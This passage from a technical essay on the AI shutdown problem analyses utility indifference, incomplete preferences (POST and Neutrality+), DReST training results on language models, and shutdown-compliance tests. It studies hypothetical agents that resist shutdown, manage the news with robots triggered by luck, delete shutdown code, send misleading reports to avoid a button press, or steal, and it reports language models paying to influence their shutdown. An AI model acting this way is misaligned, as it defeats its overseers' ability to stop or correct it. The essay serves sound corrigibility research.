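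Learning therefore shrinks the margin, because a robot that learns what people want has less to gain from asking. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants and then does the opposite of what the user says. The user gets the right result but has no control. If the user's values changed so that only obedience mattered, this chatbot would be worth −1 to the user, while shutting it down would be worth 0.

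Carey raises the deeper objection that the robot may be uncertain about the wrong thing. In one game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot would prefer the risky action whatever it learned about θ.

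When θ is 1, the human tells the robot to shut down, the faulty robot ignores the instruction, and the human loses 50. The human therefore has no strategy with a positive expected payoff, as in the game where the robot avoids its button for a trivial gain. The robot has the right beliefs about θ but is certain of its formula. Carey notes that the argument would protect the human only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

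Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two further reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. The first reason matters here because the arithmetic above assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and takes the human's answer into account in the standard way. A robot that follows a different decision rule may turn down free information.

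Uncertainty about what the human wants works better than indifference at discouraging a robot from misleading the human or building a subagent that acts without asking. An uncertain robot relies on the human's answer, so it loses useful information in either case. This incentive disappears along with the uncertainty, so a robot that is confident but wrong doesn't have it.

### What has to hold instead of the balance

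Each of these designs needs some condition to hold without exception, but none needs two expected utilities to match. Testers therefore have to search for exceptions instead of measuring the difference between the two expected utilities, as they would when testing indifference.

| Design | Effect of a small numerical error | What must hold without exception |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown as the only goal | None, since there is nothing to weigh against shutdown | No harmful route to shutdown is easier than doing the work |
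| Shutdown as a safety valve | None, if shutdown clearly ranks first | Every dangerous ability opens the inner sandbox first, and people stop when the AI shuts down |
| Ranked objectives | The bound on the chance of failure rises in proportion | The learned objective is accurate in every history, and caution penalties cannot shrink towards zero |
| Constrained optimisation | None in the reward, but any lapse in the constraints voids the guarantee | Obedience and vigilance are certain, and the human's true utility function defines vigilance and caution |
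| Duties | Matters only near the rounding threshold | The duties cover every way of interfering |
| Deference from uncertainty | Matters when the robot is nearly sure of its plan | The robot's uncertainty includes whatever its designers got wrong |

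## Repairs that use incomplete preferences

Utility indifference requires a utility adjustment that makes shutdown exactly as good for the agent as carrying on. The adjustment has to be exact because the method assumes complete preferences, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces the need for exactness to this assumption and proposes training agents with incomplete preferences.

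### Why complete preferences create a knife edge

The argument builds on two theorems from *The shutdown problem*. By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers its button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press. Thornley proves this for an agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options it has.
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present actions by that prediction.
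- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it prefers.
- It does not mind swapping one part of a gamble for another of equal value.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens as a result.

The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These options affect only the chance of a press, and the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself, so all three are gambles between the same two outcomes. The agent chooses prevention because that gives the best chance of the outcome it prefers.

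An agent with no preference about the press escapes this result. The Second Theorem, which assumes complete and transitive preferences, suggests that useful agents will rarely be in that position. Suppose the warehouse agent compares one working day that ends at noon with 100 possible days that end in the evening, on which it packs between 1 and 100 boxes. It prefers more boxes to fewer. If the noon day were exactly as good as both the 60-box day and the 61-box day, those two days would have to be equally good, but the agent prefers 61 boxes. The noon day can therefore tie with at most one of the 100 evening days, and compensation aims for that tie. In at least 99 of the comparisons, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

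### A lack of preference that survives improvements

A customer may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. The customer prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but may still have no preference between mint with chips and pistachio. If pistachio and plain mint were exactly equal in value to the customer, the customer would choose mint with chips over pistachio. Thornley uses the term "preferential gap" for a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one option. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences.

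The proposal is to build a gap of this kind between lives of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, if

- it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, and
- it lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

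The customer has no preference between mint and pistachio, but adding raisins to the mint might make pistachio the clear choice. Under POST, no improvement is large enough to create a preference between trajectories of different lengths. A warehouse agent that satisfies POST has no preference between a day that ends at noon with 1 box packed and a day that ends in the evening with 10,000. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

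### From POST to Neutrality+

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be useless as a safety measure. Thornley replies that capable agents hardly ever choose between fixed lengths of time before shutdown, because whatever they do leaves some chance of both an early shutdown and a late one. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never revise that probability, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept absurd bets against that length. Its options are therefore lotteries that all include the same possible lengths, and it can have preferences between such lotteries.

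How the agent should rank lotteries over trajectory lengths depends on a further condition, which Thornley calls Neutrality. Suppose the ice cream shop picks the flavour by spinning a wheel, and the seller offers to bias the spin for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours on the wheel will not pay. Similarly, a neutral agent with no preference between lengths will not give up anything to make one length more likely than another. More exactly, if two lotteries include the same lengths, and one is at least as good as the other given each length and better given some length, a neutral agent reliably chooses the better one.

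In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of running for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing is better by one paperclip at either length.

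Neutrality doesn't determine the choice when one option is better at one length and worse at another, as with investments. Neutrality+ covers these cases. The agent has an ordinary utility function u_l for each length *l*, and it chooses the lottery X that maximizes the sum of u_l(X_l) over all possible lengths, where X_l is X given shutdown after *l* steps. The sum isn't weighted by the probability of each length.

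Adding these utilities requires an exchange rate between lengths. Designers set it by training the agent to be indifferent between two even gambles, one that pays an extra dollar if the run is short and one that pays it if the run is long. A dollar then counts the same at both lengths. The proof of Neutrality+ moves utility between lengths at this rate, which doesn't change a lottery's value, until the lottery with the higher sum is better at every length. By Neutrality, the agent then chooses that lottery.

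Suppose the agent can either take $1 now or invest and earn $3 later. Taking the $1 earns $1 whether shutdown comes after one step or two. Investing earns $0 if shutdown comes after one step and $3 if it comes after two. The totals over the two shutdown times are $2 for taking the $1 and $3 for investing, so the agent invests.

### Errors in value

A constant error that would unbalance utility indifference does no harm under Neutrality+. If a fault adds 5 to the value of every trajectory that ends at noon, the 5 appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels. A wrong exchange rate makes the agent give too much weight to some trajectory lengths, which may lead to poor investments. But an action that is worse at every length remains worse whatever the weights are.

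Errors that vary between actions cause more trouble, especially when the agent learns its values. The agent must estimate how well each action turns out given each length, and its estimates are noisier for lengths that the action makes rare, because it has little data on them. If it picks the action with the highest estimated sum, it will tend to favour actions that make some length rare, which can mean actions that make shutdown very likely or very unlikely.

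For Neutrality to prevent resistance, resisting must also set back the agent's goals. Thornley argues that it almost always does, because the agent could use the same time, energy and computing power to pursue what it values. The exceptions include an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley calls this accidental resistance and suggests providing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

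Extra buttons would not help against the progress report that leaves out the problems and takes a minute less to write, because the people behind all the buttons have read the same report. A neutral agent, like an exactly balanced one, sends that report because it gains a minute however long it runs before shutdown. If the two reports take equally long to write and differ only in how likely they make a button press, the neutral agent has no preference between them and picks one at random.

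### Managing the news

Neutral agents also manage the news, as Thornley acknowledges. In an example adapted from the coin toss of Soares and colleagues, a money-making agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps. If a coin toss then goes badly, the agent runs for a third step and earns nothing. If the toss goes well, people will probably shut the agent down before the third step, but if they do not, it earns $3. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only if the toss goes well.

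| | Chance of $3 in a third step | Average total if it runs for two steps | Average total if it runs for three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 10% | $2 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 40% | $2 | $3.33 |

The robot raises the average for longer runs because it puts more of the lucky cases into that average. A neutral agent builds the robot if doing so uses no resources.

Thornley's main reply is that, to resist, the agent must commit itself before it learns how the coin landed. After that, resisting makes it worse off at each length, so it does not resist. If the robot costs $1, the sums are 3.33 with it and 4.50 without it, so the agent doesn't build it. It builds the robot only if the cost is below about $0.42. This gives some protection, but it depends on commitments being expensive. A software agent might be able to commit itself with a few lines of code that run after it has seen the result.

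Thornley adds that a neutral agent will take the cheapest route, which is likely to be visible. If a hidden robot costs $0.40 and an obvious one costs $0.20, the agent builds the obvious one, even if people will then almost certainly shut it down. This argument works when hiding takes extra resources, but it fails for the short, reassuring report, where concealment takes fewer.

A similar problem arises if the agent treats its survival as evidence of its power. Suppose an agent that resists shutdown and keeps running would conclude that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in its second step. In the paperclip example, resisting is then worth 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown 1 + 3, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ would prefer to resist. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting.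 In the version with a feeble attempt, resisting raises the chance of a second step by only 0.0001.

### Self-modification and delegation

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off. The ice cream customer has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint, so they might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint. An agent that foresaw such losses might make its preferences complete.

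One defence is resolute choice, which means settling on a plan in advance and keeping to it even when the agent would no longer choose it. But an agent that can bind itself like this can also commit itself to resisting shutdown after good news. Under a narrower rule, the agent never accepts an option that is worse than one it has already given up. This blocks the swap to plain mint without committing the agent to anything else.

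Neutral agents face a second money pump because chance events can reverse their preferences. Thornley compares these options:

- X gives a total of 1 in a short run and 6 in a long one, with a 20 percent chance of the long run.
- Y gives 1 in a short run and 5 in a long one, with an 80 percent chance of the long run.
- Z gives a long run with a total of 1 for certain.

A neutral agent prefers X to Y. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets Z or the option it has chosen. Given a long run, the average is 1.83 if it chose X and 2.78 if it chose Y, so before the toss it prefers Y. A trader could charge it to switch to Y before the toss and charge it again to switch back to X afterwards.

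Thornley accepts that this may give the agent a reason to change its preferences so that it sticks with Y, which could mean resisting shutdown, but replies that such changes are difficult and take resources. A neutral agent would make them in the way that used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. An agent that did change its preferences would also do nearly as well as possible by shutting down at once on all but the very best news. The strength of this reply depends on how easily the agent can edit itself.

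On delegation, Thornley argues that copying an agent is easy and preserves its neutrality, whereas building a capable agent without neutrality would probably require a new training process, which people could monitor more easily than every form of resistance. The online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a paper that tests the proposal, includes a reply to a reader conceding that POST alone guarantees nothing about subagents. The agent will create them if doing so looks good enough at each possible trajectory length.

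A further difficulty depends on how the designers define shutdown. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a particular signal. Other damage, such as being hit by a car, then does not count as shutdown, so a rubbish-collecting robot still has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic. But on this definition, ignoring the signal does not change the length of the trajectory, so POST would not stop the warehouse agent from deleting its shutdown code if doing so gained it 0.01 boxes at every length.

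Designers therefore have to give the agent a separate dislike of carrying on after the signal. This is easier than it would be for an ordinary agent, because the value of a longer run does not count in favour of deletion. The dislike has to outweigh only the 0.01 boxes. Thornley argues more generally that even "a weak and patchy aversion" to resistance is enough to deter a neutral agent.

### Training for neutrality

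Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row. In round *i*, its reward is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is its score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *k* is the number of available lengths, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in both of the first two rounds. In round three, a perfect score in another short run earns 0.9, and a perfect score in a long run earns 1.11. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. It does best by choosing each length half the time and then scoring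 as highly as possible.

Two measures track this behaviour, each with a maximum of 1 when there are two lengths. The Neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. It is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length, 0.72 if it chooses one length 80 percent of the time, and 1 for an even split. Usefulness is the average share of the available score that the agent achieves at the length it chose. Training need not produce an even split, because any genuinely random choice counts as a lack of preference. POST therefore tolerates approximate training much better than utility indifference tolerates an approximate compensation term, at least in theory.

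Cullen and colleagues first trained reinforcement learning agents in small grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They used 976 grids for training and 200 with unseen designs for testing, and compared DReST with a default reward that only counted coins. With the PPO algorithm, the DReST agents scored 0.75 on Neutrality and 0.74 on Usefulness, while the default agents scored 0 and 0.67. With A2C, the DReST agents scored 0.77 and 0.74, and the default agents 0 and 0.64. The researchers suggest that random choices made the DReST agents less likely to overfit the training grids.

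In April 2026 they also reported that a small language model trained with DReST chose to influence its human overseer 47 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the default model. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused some of their language model results. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* therefore reports new experiments on four larger models, with the order randomised and the models allowed to reason before answering. With DReST, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 with default training, and their Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

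The update also tests whether this randomness leads to Neutrality itself. In one prompt, a model has a 35 percent chance of a late shutdown and can raise it to 75 percent. Doing so lowers the score of its work from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late, but raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A neutral model would decline. A second test uses prompts where the expected gain is smaller. The table gives the share of answers that paid to influence shutdown:

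| Model | Main test, default training | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, default training | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST reduced the influence in every case, and control tests suggest that it did not just make the models more random. When paying would also have lowered the expected score, the DReST models paid in only 3 to 8 percent of answers.

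Still, none of the models is close to neutral. All four paid more often when the expected gain was larger, although a neutral agent would ignore that gain. Their training seems to have weakened their preference for longer runs without removing it. Choosing randomly between fixed lengths did not predict willingness to pay either: gpt-oss-20b had the highest Neutrality score, 0.88, but still paid in three quarters of its answers on the main test. A tester should therefore measure payments directly and vary both the price and the gain. These prompts only describe a shutdown, so they show what a model chooses in a hypothetical case.

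### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that neutrality can reduce performance by an unlimited amount. In one grid, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. A neutral agent extends the run only some of the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. Thorstad compares this with the argument that you should not pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you have not paid. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

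Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a car because paying leaves them $10 poorer whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. The driver makes a mistake because they prefer an intact windscreen. A POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This defends the agent against the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that the agent performs well. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of Usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

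Some of this loss is intended, since an agent that sacrifices resources to extend its run is interfering with its shutdown. But the agent also passes up extensions that everyone would welcome. The warehouse agent would not spend a minute asking for overtime that would double its output, so the programmers would have to offer it.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterward. The chance of an early shutdown is 99 percent if it steals and 1 percent if it works honestly. The user would get $100 on average from honest work and $3 from theft, but the agent steals because theft brings in $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to avoid theft. That is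 a good answer for a $2 theft, but not for an act whose harm people cannot undo.

In Thornley's description, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves as if it were certain that it could not affect the chance of each trajectory length, although its beliefs may be accurate. This makes it resemble a causally indifferent agent, which treats a shutdown request as set from outside. Both give weight to early shutdown as well as to carrying on, and neither needs an exact compensating term. Both refuse the sealed bet that gains one paperclip if the button is not pressed and loses a million if it is. They differ in what they infer from a shutdown. A causally indifferent agent infers nothing about an earlier coin toss, because it treats the request as set from outside. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ considers how well things go given each length, so it treats the length as evidence about the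 toss, and it builds the robot.

The comparison with an agent that cannot affect its length is also slightly too generous, because such an agent would still react to signs that people were about to shut it down. Under Neutrality+, the exchange rates that the agent learned in training fix the weight of each length. In the earlier choice between $1 now and $3 later, if shutdown after the first step is 99 percent likely whatever the agent does, taking the dollar is worth $1 on average and investing is worth only $0.03. But the sums over the two lengths are still 2 and 3, so the agent invests.

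The impossibility proof about the two warring countries implies that some such bad bets are unavoidable, because Neutrality is the proof's weak indifference condition applied to lengths. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making long-term investments that a shutdown will probably cut short. Designers can set exchange rates to match the chance of shutdown they expect, but if that chance later rises, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ will make the same kind of investment.

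## Deciding what a failed test shows

A failed test may mean that compensating an agent for shutdown does not work, or only that the test relied on an unrealistic model of the agent. Testers can investigate by dropping one assumption at a time and checking whether the failure remains, which philosophers of science call robustness analysis. For example, neutral agents have incomplete preferences and use no compensating term, yet they also manage the news, so neither complete preferences nor inexact compensation can be the cause of that failure.

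### Robustness analysis

The method comes from population biology, where every model leaves out most of what affects real animals. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended studying the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. If the models give the same result, it probably does not come from the simplifications. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

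Levins also gave an example of a fragile result. In the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth, a population of size *x* changes at the rate *r* × *x* × (*K* − *x*)/*K*, where *r* is the species' own rate of increase and *K* is the number of animals the environment can support. One can derive from this that species with a higher *r* have smaller populations on average, because a high *r* also makes a population crash faster when it exceeds *K*.

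Adding a predation term can reverse the result. Suppose outside predators remove a share *p* of the population per unit of time. If *K* is constant, the population settles at *K* × (1 − *p*/*r*). When *p* is 0.1, a species with an *r* of 0.2 settles at half of *K* and one with an *r* of 1 settles at 90 percent of *K*, so the faster-growing species now has the larger population.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, treated the idea as a general scientific practice of reaching one result by several routes. The last step of Wimsatt's procedure is to explain the cases in which the result fails to appear. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, describes four steps:

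1. Check whether a varied group of models all give the same result.
2. Find the structure they share that produces it.
3. Work out what that structure and that result correspond to in the world.
4. Vary the conditions to find out what breaks the connection between them.

Weisberg's example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model of the two populations, both rise and fall in an endless cycle, and the pesticide increases the prey relative to the predators. The cycle disappears once the model limits how many prey the environment can support, but the pesticide's effect remains, even if the model also limits how much each predator can eat.

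The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised the method in 1993. As Weisberg reports their argument, agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true, and people use the method mainly when they know all their models are false. Levins replied that observation still matters, both in choosing the shared assumption and in testing the predictions. Weisberg answers that agreement alone does not confirm a result. Ecologists trust the pesticide result because they already have good reason to think that such equations can represent populations.

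The criticism is stronger for shutdown buttons, because researchers have much weaker evidence that expected utility describes trained AI systems than that differential equations describe populations. Varying the assumptions can therefore show which of them produces a failure, but not how often real agents will fail in that way.

### Which assumption produces which failure

Most results about utility indifference rest on one or more of the assumptions in this table.

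| Assumption | What changes without it | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises expected utility | Theorems 4 to 6 no longer apply, and duties or constraints can forbid interference | An agent with complete preferences still lacks a preference about the press only at an exact tie |
| Its preferences are complete | It can lack a preference without an exact tie | It manages the news, makes bad bets and neglects its shutdown code |
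| It can influence the button cheaply | Small errors in the compensation become harmless | It neglects its shutdown code, which involves no influence over the press |
| There is only one button | Preventing a press takes more resources | A misleading report reaches everyone who has a button |
| It has no concern for the overseer's wishes | It may have its own reason to stop on request | Theorems 4 to 6, which hold for any U_N |

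The first row needs some care. Thornley notes that the three theorems in *The shutdown problem* also cover agents that do not maximise expected utility, so dropping that assumption alone does not remove the knife edge. But the theorems also assume that a preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, and Thornley points out that an agent with a correcting term like Armstrong's violates this. For example, if the warehouse agent could otherwise pack 100 boxes, a computed term makes it value shutdown at noon as much as a 100-box day. Once a new conveyor belt lets it pack 200, it values the same shutdown as much as a 200-box day. The theorems therefore count against a fixed payment, but they do not show that a computed term fails.

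Penalizing influence protects against small errors but not against every motive. The agent that stacks crates to the ceiling values its gamble at 300 boxes, compared with 100 for ordinary work, so it would arrange a press after every collapse if the penalty were below 200 boxes.

Extra buttons lower the minimum payment needed to keep the agent from interfering, but they don't raise the maximum, because an agent that wants a press still needs only one button. In the earlier example, where preventing a press cost 1, a fixed payment could fall to 90 before the agent interfered. With three buttons that each cost 1 to disable, the limit would fall to 97 − 0.9 × 3 / 0.1 = 70. The compensation must also cover every way of stopping the agent. An agent that is exactly indifferent to its button will still guard its power cable if a power cut brings no payment.

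One of the two failures that recur across different designs arises when an agent judges its actions by what happens given no press, or given a particular time of shutdown. Such an agent can gain by linking the press to its luck. This happens with the term *f*, with the version that fixes the chance of a press at 25 percent, and with neutral agents. It no longer happens when the designers set the button from outside, or calculate the compensation after the agent has seen how its luck turned out.

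The other failure arises when the quality of a shutdown has no net weight in the agent's choices before the button is pressed. The agent will then give up its ability to shut down in exchange for any gain, however small, as Theorem 6 proves for *f*. The same is true of a neutral agent that has no separate dislike of ignoring the signal, but not of an agent with causal indifference.

A designer can avoid either failure and still use some form of indifference. Bad bets are harder to avoid. The proof about the two warring countries applies to any agent that ignores its own influence on an event, so this failure comes from indifference itself.

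### Preferences before and after a request

Thorstad objects that Thornley's First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. A dog that finds something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it than leave it, but may prefer to drop it once its owner says "drop it". The theorem covers the first preference, but the second is the one that matters for a shutdown request.

Thorstad therefore changes Thornley's situation so that a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. A request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the warehouse agent values carrying on at 100 if there is no accident and shutting down at 0, and thinks carrying on has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an accident worth −10,000. Carrying on is then worth 99.9 − 10 = 89.9. If the request raises its estimate to 2 percent, carrying on is worth 98 − 200 = −102,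 and the agent prefers to shut down.

Once people have made a request, an agent that cares about their wishes will distinguish between honouring it and evading it, so the agent does not meet the First Theorem's condition that it is indifferent to tampering in itself.

Thornley defends the condition by asking how designers could be sure that an agent violates it. If trainers reward an agent for not blocking a person's way to the button, it may learn to stay out of the way but still hide its plans, make threats, build a decoy button or enlist other agents. Penalising each of these may leave the agent with a list of separate aversions and no general one. The aversion may also be too weak, holding throughout training but giving way when the agent finds a larger opportunity than any it has met before.

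Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop. An agent that does not always do what people want is still far from one that cares so little about them. Thorstad is right that the theorems alone do not show that an agent is disposed this way, but someone checking a particular design cannot assume that the agent cares about people's wishes.

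A tester can run each test with and without a clear request to stop that includes a reason. An agent that tampers with its button only when nobody has asked it to stop has a different fault from one that tampers even after being asked.

Exact compensation can also cancel the concern that Thorstad relies on. Suppose the warehouse agent counts ignoring a button press as a loss of 50. That loss occurs only after a press, so it is part of U_S, and the penalty half of *f* cancels it. The concern remains only if the agent objects to deleting its shutdown code whether or not a press follows.

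### A symptom or a tool

The Arbital entry on utility indifference presents the shutdown button as a small problem whose solution might teach researchers how to remove other harmful incentives. In a comment on the entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this mixes two motivations, one of which is getting an agent to accept a shutdown button. He saw two likely ways to do that, which were a principled treatment of uncertainty about values and an agent that adopts its users' preferences about whether to shut it down. Both would probably work if researchers solved the rest of the control problem.

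The other motivation is the intuition that corrigibility should follow from a kind of intellectual humility that nobody yet understands. Christiano objected that utility indifference, however well it works, treats some symptoms of the missing humility but does not address this motivation at all.

Soares and colleagues shared the ideal of a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, but judged that nobody was close to formalising this. They also doubted that uncertainty about values would be enough. In their example, an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction, but is unsure what satisfies them, would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better and would still resist people who tried to stop it from drugging them.

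Their criticism of penalties for manipulation is close to Christiano's criticism of indifference. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Compensation similarly leaves the agent's original goals in place and offsets one effect of those goals. An agent could pass every test of its balance without being at all inclined to consider that its goals might be wrong.

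Christiano's objection limits what we could conclude from a success. A failure also supports only limited conclusions, because the 2015 model was meant for understanding incentives, not for designing real agents. Theorem 6 covers one way of combining two utility functions, so applying it to an actual system requires showing that the system weighs shutdown in the same way.

A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* uses a real system as evidence against the theory. The commenter quotes an Arbital passage predicting that an AI will by default look for ways to prevent its shutdown once it realises that shutdown would end its actions, so researchers must have solved the button problem by then. The commenter thinks Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 already realises this, and doubts that anyone expects it to hack Anthropic to avoid retirement. This is reasonable evidence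 against the predicted timing, but it does not affect the theorems, which concern agents that maximise a given utility function.

### What tests of language models measure

Recent shutdown tests neither confirm nor refute the balancing result, because none of the language models tested has an explicit compensating term. They do show that compliance can depend heavily on the wording and setting of requests. Thorstad reports that, after the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team eliminated shutdown avoidance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests with six kinds of request and let the models check whether a request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench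 2 and 1.4 percent in recorded developer sessions. Without the check, non-compliance by Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly obeyed 26 of 32 shutdown requests planted in the task data.

### A reporting form

Reviewers can judge a proposal much faster if authors always state the same few facts. The form below covers a construction's balance, its behaviour under each kind of test and the assumptions behind the results. Authors may enter "not measured" so that reviewers know what to test next. The right-hand column describes the computed term *f* of Soares and colleagues.

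| Item | The 2015 construction |
|---|---|
| Quantities that the term makes equal | For each first action, expected U_N given no press, and expected U_S + *f* given a press |
| Who computes the term, and when | The agent, from its own probabilities, before it learns whether anyone has pressed |
| Cases where the term is undefined | A press that is certain or impossible |
| Tolerated error | An error of size *e* is harmless if changing the chance of a press by *d* costs more than *e* × *d*; neither *e* nor the cheapest influence measured |
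| Learned quantities | None; the model takes U_N, U_S and the agent's probabilities as given |
| Influence over the press at zero error | Gives up nothing to change the overall chance, but arranges presses after bad luck and prevents them after good luck |
| Manipulation for other reasons | Possible whenever it raises U_N |
| Price paid to keep shutdown working | Zero, for its own code and for subagents |
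| Bets on the press | Accepts a small gain without a press in return for any loss after one |
| Requirements met | The first; the fifth only on one reading of "otherwise maximise U_N"; not the second, third or fourth |
| Assumptions | Expected utility maximisation, three steps, one shutdown event, a satisfactory U_S |
| Failures that remain after relaxing assumptions | Bad bets under every form of indifference; managing the news and neglect of shutdown code in some other designs |
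| Evidence | Proofs and worked examples; no experiments |
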